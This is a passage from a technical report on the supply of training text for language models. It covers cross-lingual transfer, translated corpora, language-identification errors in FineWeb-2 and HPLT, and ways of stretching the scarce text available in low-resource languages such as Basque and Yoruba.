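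Villalobos and colleagues calculated that if English were 20% of the web instead of 45%, the web would hold 2.25 times as much text as they had estimated. They concluded that this would hardly matter, and as far as the exhaustion date is concerned, they are right. A factor of 2.25 delays exhaustion by 0.9 years, from 2028 to about 2029, and their 95% interval for the indexed web already spans a factor of 16.

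The lower English share affects the amount of non-English text much more than it affects the global date. At 45% English, there are 1.2 tokens in other languages for every English token, and at 20% there are four. That difference would matter a great deal to a team planning a Hindi or Indonesian model.

The correction also applies only to the estimate for the indexed web. Common Crawl's 130 trillion comes from counting addresses in every language, so a lower English share would reduce the amount of English text and leave the total unchanged. The index estimate depends on English because RefinedWeb is an English corpus, and pages in Polish or Thai rarely contain the words that the researchers looked up. For the same reason, the index estimate of 510 trillion may be too low. If Google's result counts mostly reflected English pages, the full index could hold 2.2 to 5 times as much. But even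 a fivefold increase would delay exhaustion only to about 2030, which is within the published range.

### Is a non-English token worth an English one?

A model learns English mainly from English, so tokens in different languages can't be added up as if they were interchangeable. The largest study of how much training on one language helps a model with another is *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025). *ATLAS* trained models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters in 774 experiments on the MADLAD-400 dataset, and measured how well they predicted text in up to 48 languages.

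They replaced the raw token count in the usual formula for predicting a model's performance with an "effective" one:

$$D_{\text{eff}} = S(D_t) + \sum_i \tau_i\, S(D_i) + \tau_{\text{other}}\, S(D_{\text{other}})$$

Here $D_t$ is the number of tokens in the target language, $D_i$ the number in each of the three languages most often mixed with it, and $D_{\text{other}}$ the number in all the rest. The function $S$ discounts repeated text. Each $\tau$ is the value of a token in another language relative to one in the target language, so 1 means the two are interchangeable and 0 means the other language is useless. The formula explained 70% of the variation in multilingual models' performance when it counted only the target language, and 98% when it also counted the other languages.

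The multiple for the supply of text for learning English is $1 + \tau(1/s - 1)$. If $\tau$ averaged 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, other languages would enlarge the effective supply by only 12% at 45% English, a delay of less than two months. At 20% English, they would enlarge it by 40%, a delay of between four and five months. The delays in the table above are therefore upper limits for a developer who cares only about English.

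To measure transfer directly, Longpre and colleagues trained a model on one language and then another on an equal mix of that language and a second one. They compared how many tokens each needed to reach the same performance:

$$\text{transfer score} = \frac{2d - b}{d}$$

The single-language model sees $d$ tokens (42 billion in the main comparison) and the bilingual model needs $b$. A score of 0 means the bilingual model needs twice as many tokens in total, so the second language neither helped nor hurt. A score of 1 would mean the second language's tokens were as useful as the target language's own.

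The average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. Taken at face value, −0.23 means that the bilingual model needed about 94 billion tokens, 47 billion of them in the target language, to match a model trained on 42 billion tokens in that language alone, so training on the other language did slight harm. The researchers measured only about 80 pairs and estimated the rest from experiments that used less compute, but the estimates matched the measured scores fairly well.

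Closely related languages did much better, and pairs such as Spanish and Portuguese helped each other. English was the most useful partner, ranking among the five best for 19 of 30 languages. It gained the least in return, as moving from English-only to multilingual training reduced efficiency more in English than in any of the other five languages compared. This makes text in other languages less promising as a replacement for English text, because English mostly helps other languages more than they help English.

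These scores may not carry over to the largest models. The main comparison used models with 2 billion parameters, and the scores improved as models grew, with those for harmful pairs moving towards zero. Larger models also need less text per language when they learn more languages. Longpre and colleagues calculated that a developer who quadruples the number of languages can keep performance steady with a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less for each language. Predicting English web text is also a narrow test, because a model that learned Japanese law from Japanese pages would get almost no credit for it.

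DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, argues in *ÜberWeb* that much of the harm comes from poor text. It trained models with 3 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens each, half in English and half in one of 13 other languages. Improving the selection of English text raised scores in the other language for 12 of the 13, by 3.9% on average. Improving the non-English half also raised English scores for 12 of the 13, by 1.2%. Curating both halves, with methods tailored to each language, raised non-English scores by 16.9%.

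The English result comes from comparing good non-English text with ordinary non-English text, and none of these experiments used English alone. It shows that better Spanish does less harm to English, or more good, than worse Spanish does, but it doesn't show that adding Spanish improves a model's English. The two studies also used different measures. *ÜberWeb* tested models on exam-style questions, while *ATLAS* measured how well they predicted text. Still, *ÜberWeb* makes it plausible that some of the interference in *ATLAS* comes from the quality of the text and could be avoided.

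### Turning other languages into English

Translation can avoid the transfer problem, because a model can learn from a page's content without first learning its language. Hugging Face translated text from FineWeb-2 into English with Gemma 3 27B. The result, FineTranslations, has over a trillion tokens of parallel text in English and more than 500 other languages, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FineTranslations, a Trillion-Token Multilingual Parallel Text Dataset* (2026).

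Hugging Face made the dataset mainly to improve translation, but its English side can also serve as ordinary training text. So far it adds little to the English supply. Even if all of its trillion tokens were English, they would add only about 5% to FineWeb. Translating all of FineWeb-2 would add more, but the English would be machine-written, with the translation model's errors and quirks, and some of it would repeat what English pages already contain.

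### How much developers use

Developers use far less non-English text than exists. The makers of the most capable models rarely publish their language mixes, so the table relies on more open projects. The Llama 3 figure is from Longpre and colleagues, and the figures for SmolLM3, LFM and DatologyAI's own models are from *ÜberWeb*. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) give the Apertus figure in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, a report on a family of open models built by Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre.

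| Model | Developer | Multilingual share of training tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Test models (2026) | DatologyAI | 7.75 |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Meta | 8 |
| SmolLM3 (2025) | Hugging Face | 12 |
| LFM (2026) | Liquid AI | 20 |
| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | Swiss universities | 29 (text only) |

The Apertus figure combines 20.1% from a filtered version of FineWeb-2 with 8.5% from multilingual PDFs. FineTranslations supplies another 2.8%. In the last main stage of training, where developers concentrate their best data, the two multilingual sources together fall to 18% and FineTranslations rises to 5.9%. Much of the remaining share they lose goes to code and mathematics.

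About 1.2 trillion (8%) of Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens were non-English, less than a tenth of the non-English text in HPLT 3.0. They made the training set 1.09 times as large as it would otherwise have been, which equals about five weeks of growth at the historical rate. Apertus's 29% non-English share equals four to five months of growth. If English text ran short, developers could therefore still gain most of the possible one-year delay by using more text in other languages.

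This reserve is mostly in the largest languages. *Apertus* (2025) explains that the team kept every FineWeb-2 language at its natural frequency for the first Apertus models, but filtered only the 20 largest for quality because the volume of text drops off quickly after them. For Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues used a version of FineWeb-2 that extends the filter to the 100 largest languages and keeps the best 10% of documents in each.

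## How little text do low-resource languages have, and how far can it be stretched?

Most of the world's 7,000 or so languages have no text in the open corpora, and most of the others have very little. Researchers call a language low-resource if it has too little digital text to train a capable model on that text alone. Developers can repeat the text they have, mix it with English, or add machine translations from English. All three can help, but there is little evidence for the smallest languages.

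### The smallest corpora

FineWeb-2 covers more languages than any other corpus discussed so far, but its 1,868 language-script pairs still leave out over 5,000 languages. Most of the pairs have very little text, according to Penedo and colleagues' counts.

| Documents | Language-script pairs | Share of pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or fewer | 642 | 34 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 752 | 40 |
| 1,001 to 9,999 | 271 | 15 |
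| 10,000 or more | 203 | 11 |

Nearly nine in ten language-script pairs in FineWeb-2 have fewer than 10,000 documents. At the dataset's average of 976 tokens per document, 10,000 documents hold about 10 million tokens, which is less text than a hundred novels.

The text also comes from a narrow range of sources. In 1,320 of the pairs (70%), more than half of the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites, mostly Bible sites. In HPLT 3.0, biblical sites also supply almost all of the documents in Bemba, a major language of Zambia, and 98% of those in Chokwe, spoken in Angola and neighbouring countries. A model trained on these corpora would learn from very little news or everyday writing.

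A language with many speakers can still have little text. The table combines HPLT 3.0 counts from *MultiSynt/MT* with FineWeb-2 counts from *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (Sedova, Schluter and colleagues, 2026). The speaker numbers are rough, commonly cited estimates that include second-language speakers.

| Language | Corpus | Tokens (millions) | Speakers (millions) |
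|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | HPLT 3.0 | 6,100 | 0.4 |
| Basque | HPLT 3.0 | 3,200 | 0.8 |
| Maltese | HPLT 3.0 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| Amharic | FineWeb-2 | 435 | 55+ |
| Igbo | FineWeb-2 | 146 | 30 |
| Yoruba | FineWeb-2 | 96 | 45 |

That is about 15,000 tokens per speaker for Icelandic and two for Yoruba. The corpora and tokenizers differ, but not nearly enough to explain the gap. The Amharic and Igbo figures are the amounts that Sedova and colleagues trained on, so the full stocks may be somewhat larger. For example, they used 672 million tokens of Swahili, but FineWeb-2 has 570 million words, or about a billion tokens at the 1.84 tokens per word that Penedo and colleagues measured for Swahili with Google's Gemma tokenizer.

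### Why the counts can be too high

Language identification programs do well on standard tests, which usually have similar amounts of text in each language. On the web, a common language can have thousands of times as much text as a rare one that resembles it, so even if a program mislabels only a tiny fraction of the common language's text as the rare language, there can be more mislabeled text than real text in the rare language.

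Take Gilaki, a language of northern Iran related to Persian. FineWeb-2 has 58.8 million Persian documents. Suppose that there are also 10,000 Gilaki documents, and that a program recognises 95% of them but mislabels 0.5% of the Persian ones as Gilaki. (Only the Persian count is real.) The program's precision, the proportion of documents labelled Gilaki that really are in Gilaki, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{x r}{x r + (1-x) f} = \frac{9{,}500}{9{,}500 + 294{,}000} \approx 3\%$$

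where $x$ is Gilaki's share of the documents, $r$ is the proportion of Gilaki documents that the program recognises, and $f$ is its error rate on Persian. The reported Gilaki corpus would be 30 times its true size. On a test with equal numbers of Gilaki and Persian documents, the same program's precision would be over 99%. To reach 90% on the web, it would have to mislabel fewer than one Persian document in 55,000.

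Penedo and colleagues found that the real figure for Gilaki was even lower, at 2.1%. To remove mislabelled documents, they made a list of distinctive words for each language. A word qualified if more than 85% of its occurrences in a reference collection covering all the languages were in that language. In about a third of roughly 1,900 languages, over 10% of the documents contained no listed word. The team deleted those documents unless the web address suggested that the label was right. For instance, they would keep a document labelled Nigerian Pidgin if its address contained "naija".

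Native speakers of three languages then checked 2,000 random documents to see how well this worked.

| Language | Genuine before filtering (%) | Genuine after filtering (%) | Genuine documents kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bavarian | 69.5 | 94.9 | 98 |
| Gilaki | 2.1 | 27.2 | 95 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.8 | 4.1 | 89 |

The filter nearly solved the problem for Bavarian but barely helped with Moroccan Arabic, partly because the language identification program was trained on unrepresentative Moroccan text. FineWeb-2 labels 2.4 million documents as Moroccan Arabic. If the check is representative of the published corpus, only about 100,000 of them are actually in that language.

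Contamination can also affect the filters meant to remove it. Dagbani, a language of Ghana with around a million native speakers, at one stage had 2 terabytes of text in FineWeb-2, more than German has in the finished corpus. Nearly all of it was English and German. The team used a filter that requires common Dagbani words, but they had taken those words from the Dagbani Wikipedia, where editors often paste in English articles to translate later, so the list was full of English words. After the team cleaned the Wikipedia text and made a new list, the filter removed over 99% of the documents.

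Native speakers found that 66–75% of documents in HPLT 3.0's Bosnian corpus were in the wrong language. Oepen and colleagues trace this to their language identification program, which has no label for Serbian in Latin script and so labels most of that text Bosnian and some of it Croatian. The corpus has 32 billion tokens, so only 8 to 11 billion are likely to be Bosnian if the wrong documents are of average length. In the corpus for Asturian, a language of northern Spain, 19–31% of documents are in the wrong language, usually Spanish.

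Speakers checked only 23 of HPLT's languages, and some of the others may be worse. When the HPLT team labelled each short segment of text separately, only 2% of the segments in the Sicilian corpus were labelled Sicilian, and 76% were labelled Italian. In the Egyptian Arabic corpus, 5% were labelled Egyptian Arabic and 88% standard Arabic. Short segments are harder to identify, so the true shares are probably higher, but these counts need checking. Better tests of language-identification programs would also help, because the CommonLID benchmark of speaker-labelled web text showed that earlier tests overestimate the programs' accuracy on web pages in many languages.

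Repetition inflated the older counts as well. Only 36% of the text segments in HPLT 2.0's Wolof corpus were unique, compared with 89% in HPLT 3.0.

Text in the right language may still be machine translated. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson et al., 2024) examined sentences that appear on the web in several languages and concluded that machine translation makes up a large fraction of all web text in the lower-resource languages that translation systems cover. The readers who checked HPLT 3.0 marked only 0–5% of Yoruba documents as unnatural, a category that includes very obvious machine translation. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because fluent translations would pass that check and HPLT had already filtered its text. Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for how much of the text in individual small languages is machine translated.

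### Why the counts can be too low

GlotLID, the language identification program behind FineWeb-2, has about 1,880 labels, and text in any other language is deleted or put in another language's corpus. Mislabelling may also cause Serbian to be heavily undercounted. HPLT 3.0 has 10.4 billion tokens under its Serbian label, which covers only Cyrillic script. If most of the text mislabelled as Bosnian is Serbian, about 20 billion more tokens are in the wrong corpus, and the true Serbian total is about three times the official one.

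The programs may also be better at finding some kinds of text than others. For many languages, the only clean text available for training GlotLID was the Bible, so it may recognise scripture more reliably than a chat forum or a local news site. This could partly explain why Bible sites are so dominant in FineWeb-2.

Other text never reaches the programs, because Common Crawl only samples the web and misses private groups and messaging apps. A lot of printed material has never been scanned, and many languages are mainly spoken. The 96 million tokens of Yoruba are about 43 million words, assuming GPT-4o's tokenizer, which averages 2.26 tokens per Yoruba word. A single radio station broadcasting speech around the clock at 150 words a minute would produce that many words in under seven months. Web text is clearly a small part of what people say and write in Yoruba. Transcribing the speech accurately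 would be difficult, though, since speech recognition systems also need training data.

### What repetition adds

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that the best use of a fixed amount of computation is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, now a common rule of thumb. Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. By this rule, Basque's 3.2 billion tokens would suit a model with 160 million parameters, and Yoruba's 96 million would suit one with about 5 million. Oepen and colleagues compared corpora using test models with 2.15 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

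Developers can train on the same text several times. Each full pass is called an epoch, and later epochs teach the model less than the first. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to measure how quickly the value falls. They found that $E$ epochs on $U$ unique tokens are worth about as much as

$$D' = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-(E-1)/R^*}\right)\right], \qquad R^* \approx 15.4$$

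tokens of fresh text. The constant $R^*$ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. The first few repeats are nearly as good as new text, and by about 40 epochs there is almost nothing left to gain.

| Epochs | Value as a multiple of the stock | Basque (billions of tokens) | Yoruba (billions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 12 | 0.36 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 34 | 1.0 |
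| 40 | 15.2 | 49 | 1.5 |
| No limit | 16.4 | 52 | 1.6 |

Four epochs would therefore be enough for a Basque model with about 600 million parameters. Even unlimited repetition would support a Yoruba model with only about 80 million. These estimates assume that a formula fitted to English holds for Basque and Yoruba, and that the text is varied enough for repetition to help, which is probably not true of a corpus that is mostly Bible translations.

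In an extreme case, the HPLT comparison's 100-billion-token training runs went through the Basque text about 31 times, which by the formula is equivalent to 46 billion fresh tokens. Oepen and colleagues left Basque and Galician out of the final results because scores on the test tasks didn't improve steadily during training. The tasks may have been too hard for models of that size, so this isn't good evidence against the formula.

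### Mixing in English

Repeating a corpus adds no new facts, but English text can supply missing ones if the model can use what it learns from English when it works in another language. *ATLAS* found that English was the most useful language to train alongside many others, although it didn't focus on languages with this little text.

Sedova and colleagues tested this by simulating low-resource languages with larger ones. They limited German, French, Chinese and Hindi to about 350 million tokens each and trained models on a mix of 2.5% target-language text and 97.5% English. In their longest training runs, of 100,000 steps, a model would have seen the German text about eight times.

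They also tried a method that needs only a dictionary. It replaces words in the English text with translations from Wiktionary, which is free and online. In the main version, they changed 90% of the English data and replaced up to 70% of the words in each sample. The resulting sentences are ungrammatical, but they put words from both languages in the same context, which may help the model connect them.

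The table gives average scores in the target language for models with 1.3 billion parameters. The last column is for models trained on enough target-language text to avoid repeating it. Scores aren't comparable between languages, because the tests differ.

| Language | Limited text only | With English | With word-swapped English | Ample text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 35.7 | 43.5 | 44.5 | 45.3 |
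| French | 36.7 | 44.5 | 45.2 | 47.9 |
| Chinese | 42.3 | 47.8 | 49.0 | 50.3 |
| Hindi | 37.9 | 38.4 | 39.6 | – |
| Swahili | 47.8 | 48.5 | 48.5 | – |
| Igbo | 60.1 | 61.6 | 60.4 | – |
| Yoruba | 38.2 | 40.0 | 40.7 | – |
| Amharic | 44.7 | 42.1 | 41.6 | – |

For German, French and Chinese, ordinary English text closed 70–80% of the gap between having 350 million tokens and having plenty. Swapping words added about another point, but it lowered English scores by 1.3 to 3.5 points. Limiting the swaps to scientific text, which made up less than 5% of the English data, avoided most of that loss and kept much of the benefit in most of the languages.

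Results were much weaker for the four languages that really are low-resource. Adding English raised scores by one or two points at most, and lowered them in Amharic. Word-swapping helped Yoruba slightly and hurt Igbo, and for Swahili only the scientific version helped (50.1). Small dictionaries may be one reason. The German dictionary has 48,195 entries, the Swahili one 4,197 and the Yoruba one under 700. When the researchers cut the German dictionary to a tenth of its size, the benefit shrank. There are also few tests for the four languages, and the German, French, Chinese and Hindi tests are translated from English, which probably favours models trained on a lot of English.

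### Translating English text

Translation can produce far more text than repetition. *MultiSynt/MT* describes a translated corpus of 4.8 trillion tokens in 36 languages. It has 178 billion tokens of Maltese, 182 times as many as HPLT 3.0. The ratio is 153 for Irish and 40 for Basque. By the repetition formula, repeating a corpus could not make it worth more than about 16 times its size.

This text doesn't add to the stock of Maltese the way new Maltese writing would. The Maltese and Irish versions come from the same English documents, so they contain much the same information. The approach also depends on a decent translation system, which itself needs training text. Nearly all of the 36 languages are European, and none is African.

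To test the translations, the researchers trained models with 2.15 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of either translated text or native text from HPLT 2.0. On average across Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the models trained on translated text matched the final score of those trained on native text after 28 billion tokens, and finished about 15% higher.

However, the English originals came from the highest-quality part of a filtered web corpus, and the native text hadn't been filtered as strictly. The researchers acknowledge that better source text could explain the entire gain. A fairer test would compare the translations with native text filtered just as strictly, though very little text in a small language would survive that. Many of the benchmarks are also translated from English, which probably favours models trained on translations.

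On tests written in Norwegian, however, models trained on native text did better than those trained on translated text at completing idioms and at answering quiz questions from NRK, the national broadcaster, in both of the country's written standards. They also did better on average across the whole Norwegian test suite. Models trained on translated text did better on Norwegian versions of two English tests of common sense and elementary science. English web pages are unlikely to mention Norwegian television or explain Norwegian sayings, so translating more of them probably won't fill this gap.

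The evidence on fluency is mixed. A language model rated the models trained on translations at least as fluent as those trained on native text. In blind comparisons, people preferred the native-trained model more often in five of six languages, but there were only 482 judgments in total, half of them for Swedish.

None of the five languages in the main comparison is short of text. Danish has the least, with 63 billion tokens in HPLT 3.0. The researchers didn't test whether translation helps in Maltese or Irish. Translation adds the most text in those languages, but a model has much less native writing from which to learn idioms and local knowledge.
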